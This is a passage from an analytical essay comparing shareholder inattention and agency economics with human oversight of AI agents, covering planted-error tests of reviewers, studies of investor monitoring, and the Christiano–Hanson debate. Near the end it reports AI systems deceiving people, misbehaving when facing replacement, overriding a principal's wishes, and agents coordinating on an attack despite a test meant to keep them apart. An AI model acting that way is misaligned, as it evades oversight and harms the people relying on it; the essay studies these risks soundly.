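4. Count how many she refuses, and count how many sound invoices she refuses as well.
5. Work out the results separately for flagged and unflagged invoices, for small and large sums, and for the beginning and end of a batch.

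Suppose he plants 60 invoices over three months, half of them flagged, and she refuses 24 of the 30 flagged ones and none of the others. The separate catch rates show that her signature is a real approval for flagged invoices and a rubber stamp for the rest, which her overall rate of 40 per cent would hide. The manager should either have someone sample the unflagged invoices or stop treating her signature as a check on them, rather than tell her to concentrate.

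The comparison between routine and major decisions should have its own set of planted proposals. A reviewer who waves through small payments but catches nearly every bad large one may be using her time well, as long as the small losses stay small. A low catch rate on decisions that are expensive or impossible to reverse is worrying. Anthropic's figures for prompts and plans don't show the catch rate, because nobody knows how many of the plans were bad.

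A handful of planted proposals is too few to reliably distinguish a mostly inattentive reviewer from one who reads nothing. A reviewer who catches one bad proposal in ten would miss all of ten planted ones about 35 per cent of the time, but all of thirty only about 4 per cent of the time. Thirty for each kind of decision is a reasonable minimum, and spreading them over several months would also show whether attention declines. The test needs repeating when the system, the reviewer or the workload changes.

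The difficulty of the planted cases also matters. If they are absurd, the catch rate will overstate how careful the reviewer is, and if they take an hour of investigation to spot, nobody could pass. The best source is past mistakes that reviewers approved, with the details changed.

It is fairer to tell reviewers that some cases are planted to test them, without saying when. Airport security does this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into some of the X-ray images that screeners examine. People who expect planted cases probably look harder, so the measured catch rate will be higher than it would be without the test. The extra care may disappear when the test stops, which is a reason to keep it running.

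Companies cannot plant errors to test whether shareholders are paying attention. American securities rules forbid false statements in the material that companies send to voters, so a company could not put a sham merger to a vote to see who noticed. The test is easy for the man whose assistant orders his groceries, because someone in his household can add a few unwanted items to the basket before he confirms it. For the city's road repairs, the council could add some false entries to the draft ranking that officials sign off each year. That would test the officials but not the residents, who have stopped writing in and have no role in approving the ranking.

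## Why shareholders stop paying attention, and whether AI users stop for the same reasons

Residents who no longer write to the council about road repairs and a clerk who signs for invoices she has not opened have little to gain from paying attention, so a reminder would change little. Economists have distinguished several causes of shareholder inattention and measured some of them. Not all of these causes apply to AI users.

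### What a vote is worth to a small shareholder

Suppose an investor owns $100,000 of shares in a $10 billion company, or 0.001 per cent. The shareholders are about to vote on a merger, and the right decision would add 1 per cent to the company's value, which is $100 million in total and $1,000 for her. Her vote earns her that $1,000 only if it decides the result. If the chance of that is one in 10,000, her vote is worth ten cents. Reading the merger documents would take three hours, or $60 of her time at $20 an hour. She would need a 6 per cent chance of deciding the result to justify the reading, even if it were certain to turn a wrong vote into a right one. Her decision not to read is called rational apathy, which means staying uninformed because becoming informed would cost more than the expected benefit.

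Brav, Cain and Zytnick (2019), in *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process*, apply a formula that Riker and Ordeshook devised in 1968 for political elections:

U = P × B − C + D

P is the chance that her vote decides the result, B is what the voter gains if her side wins, C is the cost of taking part, and D is any satisfaction she gets from voting itself. She votes if U is above zero. If C includes the cost of reading and D is zero, U for the investor above is minus $59.90.

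P and B both depend on the size of the holding. If P rises in proportion to the holding, an investor with twice as many shares has four times as much to gain from an informed vote, while the documents take just as long to read. Diversification, or spreading money over many companies to limit the damage from any one failure, reduces that gain. If the investor splits her $100,000 equally among twenty companies of the same size, each vote is worth a four-hundredth of what it would be if she had put all the money in one of them, and she has twenty sets of documents to read. Diversifying is sensible, but it leaves her with little reason to watch any one company.

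Brav and his co-authors tested the formula on how American individuals voted at nearly all company meetings from 2015 to 2017, using data from 46 million brokerage accounts. Most holdings were far smaller than the one in the example. The median stake was about 0.13 millionths of a company. In a $10 billion company, a stake of that size would gain $13 if the company's value rose by 1 per cent. At the average meeting, 11 per cent of accounts voted, and they held 32 per cent of the individuals' shares. Turnout was 3 per cent in the fifth of accounts with the least money and 15 per cent in the fifth with the most.

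Wealthier people may vote more for other reasons, so comparing different holdings in the same account is more informative. An account was about 0.6 percentage points more likely to vote at a company where its holding was twice as large, compared with a typical turnout of 8 to 9 per cent. This fits the formula, as does the higher turnout at badly performing companies and at special meetings, where more is usually at stake.

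Without D, the formula predicts that almost no individual would vote, but millions did. Even among accounts with less than a billionth of a company, 2.7 per cent voted. Some people voted at companies where one institution owned more than half the shares, so no other vote could change the result. Brav and colleagues conclude that some shareholders enjoy voting or feel they ought to. Shareholder turnout was higher in counties where more people had voted in the 2016 presidential election, which supports that conclusion but doesn't prove it.

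Small inconveniences reduced turnout surprisingly sharply. Some companies stopped posting the full set of papers and sent a one-page notice instead, and shareholders who received only the notice could not vote by post or telephone. Among those who had used these methods the year before, turnout fell by 45 percentage points, but it did not change among those who had voted online. A company can therefore raise turnout by making voting easier, but the investor with the merger documents would still have three hours of reading to do. Similarly, an easier approval button in an AI product does not reduce how much the user has to read.

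### When the other owners share the gain

An investor whose holding is large enough to justify the reading may still leave it to others. Suppose twenty investors each own 5 per cent of the $10 billion company, and a study costing $1 million would show how to add 1 per cent to its value. Each would gain $5 million, so any of them could profitably pay for the study alone. But each would gain more if another investor paid, which is the free-rider problem. If the study costs $8 million, nobody will pay for it alone, although the twenty together would gain $100 million. Shorter documents would help the small investor in the first example, but these twenty need a way to share the cost.

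*Investors' Attention to Corporate Governance* (Iliev, Kalodimos and Lowry, 2019) studies which investors read company filings. The Securities and Exchange Commission publishes logs showing which computers have opened these filings. The logs hide part of each computer's address, but large investors often own whole blocks of addresses, so the researchers could identify 89 mutual fund families. They counted how often each family opened the proxy statement, the document that sets out what shareholders will vote on, in the weeks before a meeting.

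From 2011 to 2017, a fund family opened the current proxy statement of about one in nine companies whose shares it held. The five largest families did so for 29 per cent of their companies. These figures probably understate how many statements the families read, since a family may also read them through a commercial service. However, a family may also open a statement without reading it.

Iliev and colleagues found that a fund family did more research on a company when other families were also researching it, whereas free-riding alone would lead families to avoid companies that others were already studying. They suggest that one investor can seldom change the outcome of a vote, so research is more worthwhile when several investors press for the same change. Each year this left 5 per cent of companies with none of the 89 families researching them, another 17 per cent with only one, and about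 6 per cent with more than ten. The neglected companies tended to be small or to have managers with strong protection against shareholders.

### Selling instead of arguing

A shareholder who distrusts the managers can sell in a minute. Arguing with them can take months and may fail, and if it succeeds she shares the gain with all the other owners. Selling passes the problem to the buyer without fixing it, usually at a lower price if the trouble is already public.

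In the Brav study, investors with accounts of every size dropped about a third of their companies each year. Individuals were more likely to sell after voting against the managers, especially in elections of directors. So at least some of those who leave had been paying attention, and when critics sell, a company loses the owners most likely to object next time.

In the filing logs, fund families with more of their money in index funds did less research, by about 6 per cent for a typical difference between families (one standard deviation). This is somewhat surprising because index funds cannot sell a company while it remains in the index they follow, which might give them more reason to watch it. The most likely explanation is how fund managers are paid.

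### Why fund managers watch less than their clients would like

A fund manager usually charges a fixed percentage of the money it manages. Bebchuk and Hirst (2019), in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance*, explain how this limits its incentive to monitor companies. Suppose a manager holds $1 billion of a company's shares and charges 0.1 per cent a year, and closer monitoring would raise the value of the holding by 0.1 per cent, or $1 million. The manager's fees rise by $1,000 a year. If that continues indefinitely and a dollar next year is worth 10 per cent less than a dollar now, the extra fees are worth $10,000 today. The savers in the fund would want the manager to spend up to $1 million on the monitoring, but the manager would lose money by spending more than $10,000.

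Competition does not close this gap for index funds, because every rival that tracks the same index gets the same rise in value without paying for it. A manager may also have reasons not to offend a company's executives, such as selling the company other services. Bebchuk and Hirst estimated that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street each spent less than 0.2 per cent of their fee income on monitoring and voting. Even if three-quarters of that work went to American companies, BlackRock spent less than four working days a year on each $1 billion holding there, and the other two spent less than two days.

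Lewellen and Lewellen (2022), in *Institutional Investors and Corporate Governance*, calculated a stronger incentive. In 2017 a 1 per cent rise in the value of one holding brought the average institution an extra $129,000 a year in fees, from $19,600 for small companies to $307,600 for large ones. They counted the new money that better results attract and averaged over all institutions, whereas Bebchuk and Hirst were describing low-fee index funds. The two calculations are compatible, because a manager can have good reason to employ people to watch its largest holdings and still do far less than its clients would want.

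Newer evidence on what managers do supports this. Heath, Macciocchi and Ringgenberg (2025), in *The Economics of Investor Engagement*, collected eleven large institutions' reports of their direct contacts with companies from 2019 to 2023. In an average year, an institution contacted about 12 per cent of its companies, including 3 per cent of those in which it held $10 million or less and 86 per cent of those in which it held $10 billion or more. For holdings of the same size, index managers made less contact than other managers, which Heath and colleagues attribute to index managers' lower fees.

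They also estimate that money spent on contact raises a small company's value by a much larger percentage than a big company's, yet small companies get less contact. Their estimates of the benefits assume that managers make contact when they expect it to pay, so the estimates reflect what managers appear to believe and do not prove that the contact works.

### Which causes apply to AI

The table shows whether the shareholders' reasons apply to each of the three kinds of AI principal. The last column gives the likely effect if the AI system makes fewer mistakes and takes on more work.

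| Cause | Single user | Organisation | Public | As the AI system improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking costs more than it brings | Often | Often | Nearly always | Grows |
| Others share the gain | No | Between departments | Yes | Does not change |
| Leaving is easier than arguing | At first | Seldom | No | Weakens as people depend on it |
| Attention is spread too thinly | With many AI agents | Yes | Yes | Grows |
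| The person checking keeps little of the gain | No | Yes | Yes, for officials | Does not change |

Free-riding cannot explain why a man stops checking the groceries his AI assistant orders, because he keeps the whole gain from checking. A check is worthwhile for him if it costs less than b × c × L, where b is the share of baskets with a mistake, c is the share of those mistakes he catches, and L is what a mistake costs him. Suppose a check takes five minutes, which he values at £1, and a mistake costs him £6. If one basket in four has a mistake and he catches them all, a check is worth £1.50 on average and he should keep checking. If the assistant improves until one basket in fifty has a mistake, a check is worth 12p and he should stop.

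Repetition probably lowers c, the catch rate, as it seemed to do among Anthropic's testers after fifty prompts. Lack of expertise can bring c close to zero. Someone who doesn't understand contracts gains almost nothing by checking one that an AI system drafted, and a lawyer would help him more than a reminder to check. The cost of checking includes whatever else he could be doing, and most people would rather do something else than confirm a grocery list. Some shareholders seem to enjoy voting, but few people can enjoy clicking through permission requests, so D is probably negative for AI users.

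Stocker and Lehr (2025) argue in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* that the better an AI agent serves its user, the more the user trusts and depends on it, and the more exposed the user is if it turns against them. They don't measure this, but data from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, show that users delegate more as they gain experience.

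According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic, which did the analysis, concludes that users move from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since about a third of all interruptions supplied a correction or missing technical information. But people who distrust the agent may give up long before their 750th session, which would raise the share of sessions run without permission among experienced users even if nobody's habits changed. The data also cannot show how many mistakes went by without an interruption.

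An organisation has both the fund manager's problem and the free-rider's. If the wholesaler's clerk misses a duplicate bill for £2,000, her employer loses the money and she loses nothing unless someone finds out, while opening all six hundred invoices would take her all day. At the insurer, the claims director may have assumed that the technical staff were comparing each new model version with the old one, and the technical staff may have assumed that the developer had done it. An organisation can deal with this kind of free-riding by assigning the job to one named person and giving them time to do it, but nobody can assign such a job to scattered shareholders. The clerk's incentives are harder to fix, because her manager sees how many invoices she signs but seldom sees the errors she misses.

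Members of the public have as little incentive to monitor as small shareholders do. Suppose a city has 200,000 residents and a better ranking of road repairs would save it £400,000 a year. Each resident would gain £2, which would not justify spending an evening on the yearly report even if one letter were certain to change the ranking. Residents also cannot leave a city as easily as shareholders can sell their shares. They may feel a stronger sense of duty than shareholders do in company elections, which may explain the letters that came in during the first year, but two years later there were none. Shortening the report would not help much when each resident stands to gain only £2. Someone has to do the checking for the residents, but the officials who could do it would keep as little of the gain as the clerk does.

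### When it makes sense to stop checking

A user who stops checking a reliable system may have made a good decision, like the landlord who cancels her inspection reports. Iliev and his co-authors found that investors do more research on companies with poor recent results, so managers with good results get less scrutiny. But a listed company publishes accounts and has a share price, so owners who were not watching can still notice a problem. The grocery shopper learned how rare mistakes were by checking, and once he stops, he won't know if they become more common. He can solve this by checking one basket in ten, chosen at random, at an average cost of 10p a week. If the assistant starts spending £3 too much on every order, he will find out after about ten weeks on average, having lost roughly £30. If he never checked, he would lose £156 in a year.

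People have less reason to stop checking when the system's success leads them to give it larger tasks. Suppose the same man lets the assistant order the materials for a new kitchen. It now makes a mistake in only one order in 500, but a mistake costs £6,000, so the expected loss is £12 per order, a hundred times what it was for groceries. A half-hour check costs him £6 and is worth making if he would catch more than half of the mistakes. Anthropic's figures suggest that people don't always supervise more when more is at stake. On its service for software developers, people had some oversight of 87 per cent of the agent's actions in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 per cent in complex ones.

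## What unwatched managers cost, and whether unwatched AI would cost more

If people watch an AI system less closely as they give it harder work, their losses can grow without anyone adding them up. Shareholders have been in a similar position for about a century. Economists have explained why unwatched managers cost shareholders money, and have tried to measure how much.

### A perk that costs more than it is worth

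Jensen and Meckling start with a manager who owns the whole company. Suppose he could fly first class to a meeting. The better seat costs the company an extra $100, and the comfort is worth $60 to him. As sole owner he bears the full $100, so he flies economy. If he has sold half the shares, the seat costs him only $50 and he takes it. He gains $10 and the other owner loses $50, so together they lose $40.

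In general, a manager who owns a fraction a of the company takes a perk that costs C and is worth V to him whenever

V > a × C

In the example, the manager starts flying first class once his stake falls below 60 per cent. Selling a few shares changes little, since a manager who keeps 95 per cent still pays 95 cents of each dollar the company spends on him. At the Pennsylvania Railroad, whose managers owned almost no shares, a $100 perk cost any one of them less than ten cents.

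Suppose a company is worth $1,000 if its founder flies economy and $900 if he flies first class, and he sells half of it. Buyers who expect him to fly first class will pay less for the shares.

| | Keeps all the shares | Sells half to a buyer who expects economy | Sells half to a buyer who expects first class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from the buyer | $0 | $500 | $450 |
| Value of his remaining shares | $1,000 | $450 | $450 |
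| Comfort of the seat | $0 | $60 | $60 |
| Founder's total | $1,000 | $1,010 | $960 |
| Buyer's gain or loss | none | –$50 | none |

The trusting buyer loses $50. The buyer who foresees the perk pays a price that allows for it and loses nothing, while the founder ends up $40 worse off than if he had never sold. Jensen and Meckling prove that, in general, when buyers correctly judge the manager's future conduct, the seller bears the whole fall in the company's value. The founder would therefore pay up to $40 for a guarantee that buyers would believe. Jensen and Meckling use this reasoning to explain why managers would publish accounts and hire independent auditors even if no law required it.

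The result depends on the buyers' foresight. Jensen and Meckling also simplify by giving the outside shareholders no votes and, at first, no way to monitor the manager. Within those limits, the model helps explain why a small shareholder can lose little by being inattentive. If other investors have studied the managers and the share price reflects what they found, she can buy at that price without reading anything, and she loses only if the managers turn out worse than expected. The man whose AI assistant orders his groceries has less of this protection. He pays the same subscription whether or not the assistant's default settings favour expensive brands, unless enough other customers notice and leave.

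Jensen and Meckling thought managers' perks cost owners less than managers' failure to pursue new ventures. As a manager's stake in the firm falls, he has less reason to look for profitable ventures, and he may avoid them because they would take too much trouble. Unlike spending on perks such as first-class tickets, these missed ventures don't appear in the accounts.

### Companies with and without an owner in charge

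The simplest way to measure the cost is to compare companies with a controlling owner to companies without one. In 1983 the economists George Stigler and Claire Friedland did this with figures from the 1930s, when Berle and Means were writing. They found no reliable sign that companies without a controlling owner earned lower profits or paid their executives more.

Harold Demsetz and Kenneth Lehn reached a similar result in 1985 with 511 large American companies. They found no significant relationship between a company's profit rate and the share of its stock held by its five or twenty largest shareholders. They argued that this was because owners choose how concentrated ownership should be. Ownership was more concentrated where profits were unstable, and so where watching the managers probably brought more benefit. It was less concentrated in regulated industries such as utilities, where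 regulators already limited what managers could do. If each company has roughly the ownership that suits it, companies with concentrated and dispersed ownership will earn similar returns.

These findings are evidence against the belief that dispersed ownership generally makes companies less profitable. They don't show that an owner who now watches could stop at no cost. Patients who see a doctor every month may be no healthier than those who go once a year, but could still suffer if they stopped going. Measuring the cost of inattention requires cases in which oversight weakened for reasons unrelated to the company.

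### Laws that made managers harder to remove

American state legislatures appear to have provided one such case. In the 1980s, corporate raiders bought companies against the managers' wishes, often financing the purchase by selling some of the company's assets. Managers who feared losing their jobs in a takeover had a reason to keep the share price up. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty states passed business combination laws, which barred a raider from merging with the company or selling its assets for three to five years unless the board had approved him in advance.

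Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used these laws to study what managers do when they have less to fear. Each law covered the companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. Delaware's 1988 law, for example, covered a New York plant owned by a Delaware company but not a New York plant owned by a California company. Both plants faced the same local economy, so a difference that opened up between them was probably due to the law. They made this comparison with 224,188 yearly records of manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995, and used a separate census for office staff.

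| Outcome | Change after the law |
|---|---|
| Production workers' wages | Up 1.3% |
| Office staff's wages | Up about 4% |
| Chance that a company closes or sells a plant in a given year (average 9%) | Down about 2 points |
| Chance that it builds or buys one (average about 6.5%) | Down about 2 points |
| Size of the company | No clear change |
| Productivity rank among plants in the same industry | Down about 1 place in 100 |
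| Return on capital (average 21%) | Down 0.8 points |

These unwatched managers opened fewer plants, although many economists had expected them to build empires. They also closed fewer plants and paid their workers more. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the average manager wants a quiet life and avoids the hard work of starting things, shutting them down and arguing over wages. This is consistent with Jensen and Meckling's guess about effort.

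The losses were modest. Workers gained part of what shareholders lost, so only the fall in productivity was a loss to everybody. The fall in return on capital is the least secure result, because it shrank to 0.2 points once Bertrand and Mullainathan allowed for large and small plants having good and bad years at different times. They also cite a survey of stock market studies that put the average fall in the value of covered companies at about 0.5 per cent, though some of those studies found no effect.

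The design has come under heavy criticism. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, argue that a law's effect on a company depended on the state's other laws, the company's own defences and court decisions. Some companies also lobbied for the law that later protected them. When Karpoff and Wittry added controls for these factors to nine earlier studies, the conclusions changed substantially.

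An earlier draft, *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments* (2015), describes one problem with the Massachusetts example. The state passed its business combination law in 1989, so a researcher would treat managers as exposed to takeovers before then. But Massachusetts and 37 other states had older laws that strongly protected managers until the Supreme Court struck down the Illinois version in 1982, so managers were well protected for nearly half of the "exposed" period. After controls were added, the effect of the business combination laws lost statistical significance for four of seven outcomes, and for five of the seven it came mainly from companies that had lobbied for the laws.

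Those seven outcomes were company-level figures such as cash holdings and debt, not the plant records. Bertrand and Mullainathan had also repeated their analysis using only data from 1987 onward, after the older laws were gone. Plant closures, new plants and productivity still fell by similar amounts. This answers the point about Massachusetts but not the others.

*State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much* (Baker, 2023) goes further, finding scant evidence that state antitakeover laws had any consistent effect. It used newer statistical methods designed for laws that take effect in different places at different times. Many legal scholars think these laws added almost nothing because any board could already quickly adopt a poison pill, which the Delaware courts had approved by the mid-1980s. The pill lets a board issue cheap shares to everyone except a raider, which shrinks the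 raider's stake.

If Baker is right, the laws hardly changed how exposed managers were, so the 2003 study would be a weak test of what inattention costs, and its small effects would not show that the cost is small.

### Investors with their minds elsewhere

Attention can also lapse while the law stays the same. Kempf, Manconi and Spalt (2017), in *Distracted Shareholders and Corporate Actions*, looked for times when a company's large investors were busy with something else. For example, a pension fund might own shares in banks and in a maker of kitchen equipment. During a banking crisis, its staff focus on the banks and watch the kitchen company's managers less, even though nothing has happened to that company. Chicago Booth Review cites the 2007–10 crisis and the dot-com boom as events that distracted investors in this way.

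Kempf and her co-authors calculated how distracted each company's institutional shareholders were from shocks to unrelated parts of their portfolios. Companies with distracted shareholders were more likely to:

- buy a business in another field, in deals that destroyed value;
- grant the chief executive share options at a suspiciously favourable moment;
- cut the dividend;
- keep a chief executive whose results were poor.

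Their shares also earned abnormally low returns. A chart in Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #65* tracks returns from six months before an acquisition announcement to three years after. By the end, returns were about –4 per cent for companies with attentive investors and almost –10 per cent for those with distracted investors. This gap of about six points is large, but it applies to companies that made an acquisition, and most companies do not make one in a given year.

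This evidence is closer to the situation of AI users than the laws are, because the owners kept all their rights and only stopped paying attention for a time. But the distraction is inferred from the fund managers' portfolios, since nobody observed their working days. A crisis in one industry can also affect others through lending or customers' spending, which the method can only partly exclude. The company managers here seem more active than those in the 2003 study, who wanted to be left alone. Both findings can be true, since a short lapse in attention gives a chief executive a chance to push through a deal he already wanted, while long-lasting security may make him lazy.

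### What kept the losses down

None of these studies found that unwatched managers regularly ruined their companies. Several things limited the damage, some without any effort from the owners.

Rival firms were probably the most important check on unwatched managers. A company that lets its costs rise loses customers to cheaper competitors, even if no shareholder notices. Giroud and Mueller, in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, found that after the business combination laws, operating performance fell significantly in industries with little competition and did not change significantly in competitive ones. Wages and overheads rose only where competition was weak. The study relies on the same disputed laws, although it is hard to see why a flaw in the laws would produce an effect only in industries with little competition.

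Share prices also helped, because buyers paid less for a badly run company, as in the perk model, and a falling price could alert owners who read nothing else. But this works only if some investors study the company, so small companies, which few investors study, benefit less.

American judges seldom second-guess ordinary business decisions, so shareholders can rarely sue over a lazy manager or a foolish acquisition. But they can sue over theft and self-dealing, and prosecutors can bring charges. These legal limits may partly explain why the typical losses came from managers' comfort and avoidance rather than looting.

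A chief executive who wants to keep his job, or get a better one, also has reason to produce good results, even if he owns no shares. The distraction study suggests that this incentive weakens when owners look away, because companies with distracted owners were less likely to dismiss a chief executive for bad performance.

Finally, managers find it hard to act together. A manager who wants to loot a large company usually needs help from the finance department, the lawyers and several other executives, and any of them could report him. Managers of different companies compete for customers and jobs, and antitrust law punishes them if they collude. So one bad manager normally harms one company. Suppose an investor splits her money equally among twenty companies, and each year one manager in twenty does something that costs his company 10 per cent of its value. She loses about 0.5 per cent a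 year, which she might never notice.

### Whether a cleverer agent is a worse one

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which delegation to AI goes wrong gradually. People can train machines to pursue whatever they can measure over a short time, such as profits, votes or fewer complaints to the police, but it is much harder to train them to pursue what people actually want. As the machines get better, the measurements improve while the things they were supposed to stand for get worse. Investors in his account believe they are having an impact because their advisers manipulate them into believing it. There may be no single moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. In a second, faster stage, systems that happen to seek influence become entrenched and people lose control altogether.

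Christiano's investor, unlike the shareholders of the 1930s, may be paying close attention. She reads the reports, but her advisers have learned to write reports that satisfy her. Attention does not help someone who can see only what the agent prepares. The insurer is already partly in this position, because its directors judge the claims assistant by a summary the assistant compiles.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson replied that Christiano was describing a very large agency failure, and that economists had found nothing like it in decades of studying agency failures. He uses the idea of an agency rent, which is what an agent earns beyond the least it would have accepted, because the principal cannot see everything it knows and does. For example, a landlord who cannot tell how hard a letting agent tries might pay him £1,000 so that he fears losing the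 job, even though he would work for £900. The agency rent is then £100.

Hanson expects the losses from delegation to grow roughly in step with its benefits. If delegated work is worth £1,000 and the principal loses a tenth of it, she keeps £900. If better agents double the value of the work and the loss stays at a tenth, she keeps £1,800. She would be worse off with the better agents only if the loss rose above £1,100, or 55 per cent of the total. Hanson knows of no support in the literature for a jump like that. Economic models usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, which in effect makes them infinitely clever, and the agents' rents are still modest. He doubts that a twelve-year-old king choosing people to run his kingdom would do worse, on average, by choosing abler ones. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks AI is radically different.

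Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, answered with examples of real child kings in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019). Edward V of England's protector deposed and probably killed him, and Athitayawong of Ayutthaya's chief administrator removed him after 36 days. Armstrong thinks that economists find modest losses because they study agents whom institutions can punish, and that Hanson's argument works only if institutions or rivals can also restrain AI systems. A commenter on his post pointed out that a list of deposed children proves little without evidence that advisers deposed child rulers more often than adult ones. Still, the examples show that an agent whom nobody can punish may do far worse than shirk.

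Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the economic models in 2020 and concluded that they rarely fit the case of AI. Most of the models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out nasty surprises. After a long search and conversations with specialists, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. The models also assume that a court will enforce the contract, and small changes in their assumptions can greatly alter the results.

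Carlier and Davidson also put Hanson's reading to Christiano, who rejected it. Christiano's scenario requires only ordinary rents, which AI systems could accumulate and later use to influence the world. A broker who takes a normal commission for thirty years may become more powerful than any of his clients, even if he never served any of them badly. Software may accumulate access rather than money. The insurer's assistant gained influence when the company moved its claims staff to other work, though no single claim showed a loss.

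Hanson answered that he had claimed only that the other side carries the burden of proof, and that any theory can be criticized for its assumptions. He is right about the burden for ordinary business use, where customers can compare suppliers and sue them. But a theory that rarely considers principals less capable than their agents gives little evidence about that situation either way. Hanson also thought in 2019 that it was too early to work on such problems, since nobody yet knew the details of powerful AI. That objection is weaker now that companies sell AI agents whose behavior people can study.

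### Hanson's conditions in 2026

Hanson lists the conditions that make delegation harder, according to the agency literature. Each can be compared with current AI systems, so they offer a more concrete test than the argument about cleverness.

| Condition that makes delegation harder | Company managers | AI agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's knowledge and actions are hidden | Partly, though colleagues see a good deal | Actions are easy to log, reasons are not |
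| Information about results is noisy | Often, as profits depend on luck too | Little for code that must run, much for advice |
| Effort and results are loosely connected | Yes | Less so, because a tester can repeat the task |
| Both sides are impatient and dislike risk | Often | The user may be, but the software draws no salary |
| The agent is hard to replace | At the top, often | At first no, later often yes |
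| The principal can threaten extreme outcomes | Dismissal, seldom worse | Permanent shutdown |
| Agents can easily coordinate | With difficulty | Often, especially copies of one model |

Two of the conditions favour AI. Repeated tests make it easier to separate a system's ability from luck, and nobody has to pay software extra for bearing the risk of a bad year. Much of the economic literature on managers' pay is about that cost.

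Hidden knowledge is a harder case. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) discuss systems in which one AI agent assigns subtasks to others. They name three things the supervising agent can't see. Each subordinate works from its own limited store of recent text, which the supervisor does not share. The numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour are very hard to interpret. The reasoning behind an answer usually stays inside the model, which may compose its explanation afterwards. A human user is one step further removed, so he may be unable to tell why the system took its actions even with a complete log of them.

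Hidden knowledge does little harm if the agent wants what the principal wants. Rauba and his co-authors argue that this is no longer a safe assumption, and cite tests in which models deceived people or pursued goals of their own. In some simulations, models from several developers misbehaved when they faced replacement or a conflict between goals. This is relevant to Hanson's condition about extreme threats, since an agent with a lot to lose has more reason to hide bad news. However, the testers designed those situations to create a conflict, so the results show that misbehavior is possible but are little guide to how often it happens in ordinary work.

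A comment under Hanson's post mentions a 2023 experiment in which Steve Phelps and Rebecca Ranson reported that agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's wishes in a simple online shopping task. Those models are long out of date, but the setting is almost exactly that of the man with the grocery assistant.

Coordination is the condition that has changed most, and the change removes the last limit that protected shareholders. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had worked together on a real attack during a July test that was supposed to keep them apart. To cooperate like this, managers would have needed meetings, trust and a way to share the proceeds.

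Copies of one model can also make the same mistakes without communicating. Suppose 500 of the claims the insurer receives in a year are fraudulent, and the assistant misses 50 of them. If a second, unrelated system also checks every claim and misses one fraud in ten, independently of the first, only about five get through. If the second system is a copy of the first, it will probably miss much the same claims, and nearly all 50 may get through.

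The investor with twenty companies loses protection in the same way. If the same AI model makes the important decisions in all twenty and fails badly in one year out of twenty, her average loss is still 0.5 per cent a year. But she loses the whole 10 per cent in that one year, when everyone else whose companies use the model loses money too.

A small change in one AI system can also cost more than the same change in one person. Suppose the insurer's assistant settles 40,000 small claims a year at an average of £200, and a new version from the developer pays 3 per cent too much. The insurer loses £240,000 a year, although no payment breaks the £500 limit. If twenty people shared the work and one of them began paying 3 per cent too much, the loss would be £12,000, and his average would stand out against the other nineteen. With only one assistant, someone at the insurer would have to compare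 its average payment with last year's, and would probably see the change within a month or two if the mix of claims had stayed the same.

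## Appointing a board to watch on the owners' behalf

Comparing the claims assistant's average payment with last year's might take someone at the insurer an afternoon a month, but nobody has the job. In a company, shareholders elect a few directors to do this kind of checking on the managers, so that most shareholders don't have to. The shareholders then need to judge only the directors, which is easier than judging the business, but the arrangement fails if the directors are as inattentive as the shareholders were.

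### Proposing and approving in different hands

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide a decision into four steps:

1. Initiation: someone proposes a course of action.
2. Ratification: someone chooses which proposals go ahead.
3. Implementation: someone carries them out.
4. Monitoring: someone measures the results and sets the rewards.

The same people usually initiate and implement a decision, because they know the work. Fama and Jensen argue that if these people do not bear most of the gains and losses from the decision, others should ratify and monitor it. A shop manager may propose and buy a new freezer, but head office should approve the purchase first and check the electricity bills afterwards. One person can propose some decisions and ratify others, as long as nobody does both for the same decision. Accountants follow this rule when they advise that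 the employee who sends out bills should not also record customers' payments.

Large companies, professional partnerships, charities and mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders, all have decision makers who risk little of their own money. They also all have some form of board that can hire, dismiss and pay the top managers and ratify important decisions. Fama and Jensen infer from this pattern that separating the management of decisions from their oversight helps such organisations survive. This evidence is indirect, since company law requires a board whether or not it does anything useful.

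Fama and Jensen expect small, simple businesses to be different. If one or two people know everything relevant to the decisions, a separate approver would know too little to help. The people who make the decisions should therefore own the business, perhaps with relatives or business associates who can monitor them. These decision-makers give up the safety of spreading their money over many companies, but they bear the losses from their own mistakes.

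A large company's board normally has inside and outside directors. The insiders are managers, who know the business and one another's work. The outsiders settle disagreements among the managers and handle matters in which managers have a personal interest, such as their pay. Fama and Jensen think outsiders do this work for the sake of their reputations. Most are senior managers elsewhere, and a board seat lets them show that they are good at supervising. Their fees are small, but their reputations suffer if the company does so badly that a raider takes it over.

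### Who picks the directors

Fama and Jensen think it is natural for managers to nominate the outside directors when a company's internal controls work well, because managers know what expertise the board lacks. But a director may then feel loyal to the managers she is supposed to supervise.

*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) calls a director co-opted if they joined the board after the current chief executive took office. In its sample of large, medium-sized and small listed American companies from 1996 to 2010, an average of 47 per cent of directors were co-opted. Only 35 per cent had joined before the chief executive took office and were also independent, meaning they had no job or substantial business with the company.

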